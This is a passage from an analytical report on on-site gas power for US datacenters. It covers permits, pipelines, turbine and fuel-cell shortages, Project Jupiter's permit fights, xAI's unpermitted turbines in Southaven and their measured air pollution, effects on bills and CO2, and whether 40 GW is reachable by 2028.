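The law gives regulators a year to decide on a major source once the application is complete, but nobody publishes national data on how long they take. Texas can be much faster. The application for the 7.65 GW plant at GW Ranch, now Amazon's, was filed in August 2025, and the state had issued the permit by January 2026, according to documents published by Thomas. But Texas may not stay open to new projects. Day and Chediak reported in August that Governor Greg Abbott had recently announced a pause in datacenter approvals, though the state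 still issued the permit for Shackelford's 620 engines in November.

A permit is weak evidence that anyone will build the plant. Holbrook and colleagues found a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas that got its permit within four weeks for a $900 fee. The permit required no tenant, financing, machines or gas supply. More than a third of the capacity in Cleanview's June table had permits, but we can infer little from that share about how much will open by 2028.

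### Gas, machines and workers

The US has plenty of gas, but a plant needs a pipeline that can deliver enough of it on the coldest day. A firm contract reserves space in the pipeline, while an interruptible contract lets the pipeline company cut off the customer when demand is high. S&P Global reported in May that pipeline companies and gas utilities were announcing deals to supply on-site plants at datacenters.

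Firm gas contracts show how much of a planned plant's capacity has a committed fuel supply. The developer of Anthropic's planned campus in Hubbard, Texas, applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW of generators, but Holbrook and colleagues found a gas contract large enough to run only about 750 MW. The developer may sign more contracts later, or it may have asked for a larger permit than it needs. For now, a tracker that counts permit applications will report about seven times as much capacity for this campus as one that counts contracted gas.

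Developers in Texas can often build a pipeline with approval from a single state agency, plus federal permits for any water crossings. But a company building a private line can't force landowners to sell, so one refusal may mean a new route. Pipelines that need federal approval take longer. A 13-mile line for the utility plants that will power Meta's Louisiana campus should take 19 months from its federal filing to first gas, even though it needs no compressor station. Suppliers such as VoltaGrid can truck in compressed gas while a site waits for its pipeline.

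Equipment is so scarce that places in the delivery queue have become valuable. Holbrook and colleagues report that speculators have ordered turbines, mainly from GE Vernova and Siemens, and paid deposits without having a datacenter site. One buyer paid 16% above the original price for a delivery slot, or 46% more once all costs were included, to get a turbine within a couple of years instead of around five.

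Turbines from failed projects are also being resold. They can still end up at datacenters, but utilities want the same machines, and a turbine that a utility buys will probably supply the grid. Resale is therefore a reason to expect fewer behind-the-meter plants than turbine orders imply, even if every turbine eventually runs.

Engines and fuel cells have shorter queues, but their makers can produce only so many. In June, Bloom could make about 1 GW of fuel cells a year and planned to double that by the end of 2026. Even at the higher rate, Project Jupiter alone would take all of Bloom's output for more than a year. Crusoe, which builds datacenters for OpenAI, had bought every conventional turbine it could get, so it ordered 1.2 GW of turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. Boom plans to start deliveries in 2027.

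A site with all its generators can still be waiting for transformers, switchgear and control systems. Holbrook and colleagues think this equipment is increasingly the bottleneck, partly because the datacenters themselves use the same kinds of equipment.

The plant and the datacenter also compete for workers. SemiAnalysis estimates that datacenter construction will be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. Electricians do about 30% of the work on a site, and engine plants need many of them. Suppliers are moving as much work as they can into factories, because assembling electrical and mechanical systems there can cut licensed electricians' hours on site by about 85%.

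Combined-cycle plants face a different labour shortage. The US has only about 10,200 boilermakers, who assemble the plants' high-pressure steam equipment. Thomas found just one behind-the-meter project that planned to use the large turbines typical of these plants, so the shortage should slow utilities more than datacenter developers. The resulting delays to new grid supply could push more datacenters towards engines and fuel cells.

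### Project Jupiter

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico has had trouble with its permit and its gas supply. In November 2025 its developers applied to build two gas plants, East and West, each designed to keep emissions just under the 250-ton limit. The West plant would have had 54 turbines totaling about 1,677 MW. The East plant would have been larger and could have emitted 521 tons of NOx a year, but the developers offered to limit it to 248.9 tons.

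The state's Environment Department objected that it couldn't enforce a cap so close to the threshold. The developers lowered the cap for each plant to 245 tons, and the department said it intended to approve both applications. It then received about 7,155 public comments and agreed to hold a hearing. On April 27, 2026, the developers withdrew the applications and said they would use 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons of NOx a year.

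Opponents went to court over the new application. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit proceeding and suspended an emergency authorization to use water from a new well for construction (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization*). On September 1 the justices refused to let even part of the permit proceeding resume.

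On September 17, the New Mexico Supreme Court lifted its stay on Project Jupiter's permit proceeding (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). The justices voted unanimously to let the proceeding continue and rejected an environmental group's challenge. The court also restored the site's access to groundwater. The ruling removed the legal obstacle to a decision on the permit but didn't grant it.

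In October it emerged that new modelling of the fuel-cell plant had doubled the estimated concentrations of some pollutants, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). Oracle then promised to cut the site's emissions by more than 30%, according to Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026). The Environment Department had until November 23 to decide on the air quality permit, but Heatmap News thought the deadline might slip. The permit was still undecided on October 30, and Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the schedule unrealistic.

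Even with a permit, the fuel cells will need gas. The company building the Green Chile pipeline had promised to finish it by August 15, 2026, but on that date it didn't have an approved route. It moved the deadline to February 1, 2027. To meet that deadline, it would need federal approval within about two months of Holbrook and colleagues' September article. They had tracked 33 comparable pipelines, and regulators hadn't approved any of them before the public comment period closed. Holbrook and colleagues therefore expected the pipeline to start delivering gas in April or May 2027.

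In October, New Mexico's attorney general added to the risk of delay by objecting that FERC's review of the pipeline was inadequate (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*). SemiAnalysis made its estimate of full power by mid-2028 before both this objection and the dispute over emissions. A delay of more than about six months would take some of Jupiter's 2.45 GW out of the 2028 total.

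Nebius had similar trouble in Vineland, New Jersey, where it is supplying computing to Microsoft under a $17.4 billion contract. Seven of the nine planned deliveries depended on a 400 MW gas-engine plant, but the plant's air permit was difficult to get. In May 2026, Nebius ordered 328 MW of Bloom fuel cells, almost certainly as a replacement, and expected to start using them later that year.

### The pace needed to reach 40 GW

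In June, Cleanview estimated that US datacenters would have 5 to 13 GW of behind-the-meter power by the end of 2027. Reaching 40 GW by the end of 2028 would then require adding 27 to 35 GW in one year, or 64 to 83% of the 42 GW of new datacenters assumed for 2028 in the earlier reconstruction.

These percentages compare different quantities, because Cleanview counts generator capacity, while SemiAnalysis's 40 GW is probably datacenter load. The table adjusts for this using the earlier allowance of 10 to 17% for spare generators.

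| Meaning of the 40 GW | Load to add in 2028 | Share of 42 GW of new datacenters |
|---|---|---|
| Datacenter load | 28–36 GW | 67–85% |
| Generators, including spares | 23–32 GW | 55–76% |

The correction is modest. On either reading, behind-the-meter plants would have to power more than half of a record year's new datacenters.

The autumn figures make a bigger difference. With 4.9 GW already operating, Cleanview's low case of 5 GW would mean that almost nothing opened during 2027. If developers instead finish all 15.8 GW under construction by the end of that year, the total would be 20.7 GW of generators, enough for 18 to 19 GW of load. Reaching 40 GW of load would then take another 21 to 22 GW in 2028, or 50 to 53% of new datacenters. The earlier reconstruction left about that much for behind-the-meter power if the grid gained 20 GW a year.

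But developers are unlikely to finish everything by then, since the largest plants open in stages. Epoch AI expects the tenth building at Shackelford to start operating only in November 2028.

Developers would have to add 1.5 to 1.6 GW of generators a month from October 2026 to the end of 2028 to go from 4.9 GW to the 44 to 47 GW that 40 GW of load requires. Cleanview's operating total rose by about 0.6 GW a month between its June report and October, and some of that increase may come from the new counting method. At that pace, developers would have about 20 GW of generators by the end of 2028. They should speed up, since much more is under construction, but they would need to average about two and a half times the recent pace.

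Most of the machines would also have to be on order already. At the delivery times Pandey and colleagues gave, an engine ordered in December 2026 would arrive between March and December 2028, and the larger models can take another ten months to install. Fuel cells and engines from a supplier's existing fleet can arrive sooner, but probably not in the tens of gigawatts. The 44 to 47 GW the forecast needs is about 60% of SemiAnalysis's September order book, and it would have to be running at US datacenters within 28 months of that count.

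## Effects on electricity bills, air quality and emissions

Running 44 to 47 GW of private generators at datacenters could change what other customers pay for electricity and gas, and would pollute the air near the plants. Opposition to these effects could stop some of the plants from opening by 2028.

### Who pays for the grid

Supporters of on-site power say it protects utilities' other customers. A utility that takes on a large datacenter may have to build power plants and lines for it, and other customers may pay part of the cost, or nearly all of it if the datacenter never opens. A company that builds its own plant bears that risk itself. Stephen Lacey, who hosted Hade and Shah's discussion on Latitude Media, said many off-grid developers sincerely believe they are protecting other customers.

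Shah replied that datacenters with behind-the-meter power are raising electricity bills. They buy transformers, turbines and batteries that utilities also need, which drives up equipment prices. They also don't add to utilities' power sales. Lines and substations cost about the same however much power flows through them, so a utility that sells more power can charge less per MWh to cover them.

Each year, a hypothetical utility has fixed costs of $1 billion and sells 20 million MWh. A 1,000 MW datacenter would buy another 8 million MWh a year. In the table, all customers are assumed to pay the same fixed charge per MWh.

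| Situation | Fixed costs a year | Sales | Fixed charge per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datacenter stays off the grid | $1.00 billion | 20 million MWh | $50 |
| Datacenter joins, adding $250 million of costs | $1.25 billion | 28 million MWh | $45 |
| Datacenter joins, adding $600 million of costs | $1.60 billion | 28 million MWh | $57 |
| Utility adds $600 million of costs, but the datacenter never opens | $1.60 billion | 20 million MWh | $80 |

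The datacenter lowers everyone's charge if serving it adds less than $400 million a year to the utility's costs. At $2,000 per kW, 1,200 MW of new generators would cost $2.4 billion, or about $240 million a year if annual financing and upkeep come to 10% of that. So Shah is right about this utility if it needs only a new power plant, and even more so if a flexible datacenter can use existing capacity. The supporters are right if the datacenter also needs new transmission lines expensive enough to push the total above $400 million a year. A utility can guard against that by making the datacenter pay for its share of the equipment whether or not it uses it.

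In PJM, a datacenter on the grid can also raise the price of existing capacity. PJM bought 138,318 MW in its July auction, so each increase of $10 per MW per day would cost customers about $500 million a year. An off-grid datacenter doesn't add to auction demand. But the price has already hit its cap, so for now another datacenter on the grid would reduce PJM's reserves instead of raising the price.

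Shah's point about equipment is probably weaker than his point about sales. Suppose the hypothetical utility must replace a 1,200 MW plant, and competition from datacenters adds 16% to the cost, the premium one buyer paid for a turbine slot. That adds about $2 per MWh to the fixed charge. A datacenter on the grid may also need new generators, which its utility would buy. Going off-grid worsens the equipment shortage mainly because an isolated site needs its own spares and can't use the grid's idle capacity.

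Most on-site plants are meant to supply a datacenter until it connects to the grid, so the utility usually loses the sales for only a few years. After that, the datacenter's purchases could benefit the utility's other customers.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The biggest fight over air pollution concerns xAI. Its first Memphis datacenter, Colossus 1, used 35 temporary gas turbines without air permits, according to TIME. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that county officials said the turbines didn't need permits, then granted permits for 15 of them in July 2025.

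*State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that the plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers xAI's Colossus 2 started with 18 turbines in August 2025 and had 69 by July 2026, none with an air permit. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI that it didn't need permits because the turbines were "mobile" (on trailers) and "temporary" (each would stay for less than 12 months).

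Federal rules exempt portable engines that stay on a site for less than a year. But Holbrook and colleagues explain that this exemption applies only to reciprocating engines, because a separate federal emission standard covers all but the smallest turbines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed this in January 2026. Opponents also dispute that the turbines are mobile. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026), they say each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long.

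In March 2026, the state's permit board unanimously approved a permit for 41 turbines at xAI's permanent 1.2 GW plant. The permit requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst to turn most of the NOx into nitrogen and water. The civil rights organisation NAACP and two other groups appealed against the permit the following month.

The permanent turbines arrived late. On July 30 the state agreed to let 13 of the temporary ones stay past their 12-month limit, three of them by up to five months. Most of the 69 must shut down by April 2027 and the last by July 14, 2027. xAI said it was removing them rapidly as permanent power came online and spending millions of dollars to reduce noise.

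### The NAACP's lawsuit

The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which allows citizens to sue polluters. It wants the court to order pollution controls and impose fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May it also asked for an immediate order to stop the turbines until they had permits.

The US Justice Department sided with xAI in June and called the datacenter "a matter of paramount national security" (Lin (2026), in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but ruled that it couldn't have the case dismissed. The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit (Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

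On October 30, Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that she found the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources". She accepted that the state had told xAI otherwise, but said the state's view didn't bind the court. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't shut down the turbines.

### What the turbines did to the air

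Two research groups have measured the pollution in Southaven with TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument. It takes hourly daytime readings of nitrogen dioxide (NO2), a nitrogen oxide that irritates the lungs.

*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang et al., 2026) found that the amount of NO2 in the air within 5 km of xAI's turbines rose by about 49% in April to July 2026, compared with the same days and hours in the two previous years. This estimate subtracts the change in similar areas 10 to 20 km away, which removes most effects of weather and regional traffic. Data from a second satellite showed that the increase was the most unusual among 656 US urban locations. NO2 rose as xAI added turbines, and it spread downwind, so there is little doubt that the turbines were the source.

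About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increases, and 76% of them are Black. Two-thirds live in Tennessee, which had no say in Mississippi's decision. The nearest official NO2 monitor that was recently active is 25 km away.

Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* that the plant released an average of 870 kg of NOx an hour after February 2026, about 19 times what the permit for the 41 permanent turbines would allow. Qiang and colleagues estimated only 216 kg an hour for April to July, using the number of turbines, their running times and each turbine model's emission rate.

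The lower figure looks more plausible. A rate of 870 kg an hour would come to about 8,400 US tons a year, but the NAACP's own lawyers put the plant's potential emissions at more than 5,000 tons in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Gas deliveries to the site also suggest 181 to 309 kg an hour for mid-July to September. The satellite estimate could still be right if the turbines pollute much more in use than in tests. Even 216 kg an hour is more than four times the permitted rate.

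Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, with damages of $49 million, and that more than 80% of the deaths are outside Mississippi. The deaths come from fine particles that form as the turbines' NOx drifts downwind. A newer estimate of how deadly such particles are raises the figure to about 8.5 deaths a year. Neither figure includes childhood asthma or harm from ozone or from particles that the turbines emit directly.

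The NAACP cites a study estimating that the permanent plant will also cause $30 to $44 million in health damages a year. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health estimated damages of $53 to $99 million a year for a site in densely populated northern Virginia.

University of Tennessee researchers working with TIME found that average NO2 levels in the area near Colossus 1 had risen by 3%, but peak levels right around the datacenter had risen by 79%.

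An on-site plant can cause less smog than grid power if it has selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes NOx from the exhaust, but it causes much more without it. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the Southaven turbines with SCR emit 0.04 kg of NOx per MWh, while those without it emit 0.46 kg. The power plants that would meet extra demand on the regional grid emit about 0.18 kg.

SCR on a new turbine prevents damage worth about 1.5 to 1.6 times its cost over 30 years. If regulators consider only one temporary stay at a single site, or only the damage within Mississippi, SCR appears to cost more than it is worth. Yet a "temporary" turbine can move from site to site for decades, and the company that leases turbines to xAI depreciates them over 25 years.

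### Carbon dioxide from 40 GW

SCR doesn't reduce carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, which depend on how much gas a plant burns. If the 40 GW is peak datacenter load, average load is 80% of the peak, and gas supplies all the power, the datacenters would use roughly 280 million MWh a year, equivalent to about 7,000 hours at full load. Burning a million BTU of gas releases about 53 kg of CO2. The table uses typical fuel needs for each machine and a rough average for the US grid.

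| Source of power | Gas per kWh | CO2 per MWh | CO2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells or combined-cycle plants | 6,500 BTU | 345 kg | 97 million metric tons |
| Reciprocating engines | 8,500 BTU | 450 kg | 126 million metric tons |
| Simple gas turbines | 10,000 BTU | 530 kg | 149 million metric tons |
| Average US grid power | – | 360 kg | 101 million metric tons |

Adding 40 GW of on-site gas power would raise CO2 emissions from US power plants, now roughly 1.45 billion metric tons a year, by about 7 to 10%. The likely mix of engines, turbines and fuel cells would put the increase somewhere in the middle of that range. Holbrook and colleagues say accepting 30% lower efficiency to get power sooner is an easy choice for AI companies. A machine that is 30% less efficient burns 43% more gas for the same electricity.

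Published figures are broadly consistent with this estimate. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that xAI's 41 permanent turbines could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. If those are US tons and the plant runs nonstop, that is about 520 kg per MWh, close to the table's figure for simple turbines. Day and Chediak reported in August that datacenter gas plants would raise US power emissions by 20%. If that figure covers all 126 GW that BloombergNEF was tracking, the 44 to 47 GW of generators needed for SemiAnalysis's forecast would raise emissions by about 7%.

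Moving the same demand to the grid wouldn't necessarily save much CO2. If utilities met it with new combined-cycle plants, emissions would be about 97 million tons. If they kept old coal plants open, which emit about 1,000 kg per MWh, emissions could be higher than from any of the on-site options. Large savings would require much of the extra power to come from new solar and wind. That is plausible over time, since they make up most of the new generation joining the grid. If an on-site plant becomes a backup once the datacenter connects to the grid, most of the plant's own emissions would end.

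### Gas demand and prices

On these assumptions, 40 GW of generation would burn 4.8 to 7.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, or roughly 4 to 7% of current US production. Efficient plants on the grid would burn about 4.8 billion to meet the same demand, so simple turbines would burn up to 2.6 billion cubic feet a day more.

Off-grid datacenters could also affect household bills by raising the price of gas. If their demand raised gas prices by $1 per million BTU, power from a combined-cycle plant would cost about $6.50 more per MWh. A household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay up to $65 more for electricity, plus about $50 more for heating if it burns 50 million BTU of gas. The actual rise in gas prices would depend on how quickly companies drill wells and build pipelines.

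Datacenters would have little reason to cut back, so households and factories would cut back more. The same $1 increase would cost a campus with 1 GW of IT capacity $80 to $120 million a year, about 1% of what a cloud company earns from renting out the campus's chips.

### Opposition and the 2028 deadline

Opposition to datacenters has spread quickly. Roberts's podcast *Making sense of the data center backlash* discusses more than 120 local or state moratoriums across 38 states. Arnab Pal, who runs the clean-energy campaign group Deploy Action, said on the podcast that the backlash affected 75 projects worth $130 billion. He also cited a Gallup finding that 70% of Americans oppose having a datacenter near them.

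At about $50 billion per GW including chips, $130 billion would pay for 2.6 GW of datacenters. If the $130 billion covers only buildings, it could represent about 12 GW. Both amounts are small compared with the roughly 93 GW that SemiAnalysis seems to expect between 2026 and 2028, but 12 GW would be a large loss if most of it were behind the meter.

Shah expects developers to respond by moving to places that haven't blocked them, as happened with fracking. That may preserve the long-run total, but it would do less to preserve the 2028 total. A project that starts again elsewhere in 2027 needs new land, permits and a gas supply, and construction alone takes more than two years on average, according to BloombergNEF.

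State governments can slow construction more than most towns can. Holbrook and colleagues expect Texas to host more behind-the-meter capacity than any other state, so Governor Abbott's pause on datacenter approvals, if it lasted long, would reduce the capacity built by 2028 more than dozens of local bans would. In New Mexico, disputes over permits and pipelines have already held up one large site, Project Jupiter.

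Congress has done less so far. The Senate opened an inquiry into many of the developers in Thomas's first survey, according to Cleanview. An inquiry can embarrass a company or push a regulator to act, but it can't stop construction by itself. In April, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) published a letter to the EPA about "serious and ongoing Clean Air Act violations" in Southaven. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on datacenters.

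The Southaven case could have a more direct effect, because Brown's ruling makes it riskier for developers to run trailer-mounted turbines before they have a permit, even though it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. xAI started its first turbines there about seven months before it got the permit for its permanent plant, and it still depended on temporary ones in July. Krawczyk reports in *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won’t fix the problem* that in May Musk bought APR Energy, which operates more than 1 GW of portable generators. If other courts agree with Brown, those machines will be much less useful for starting a datacenter quickly. Developers could switch to portable engines, which can still qualify for the federal exemption, but there is already a queue for them.
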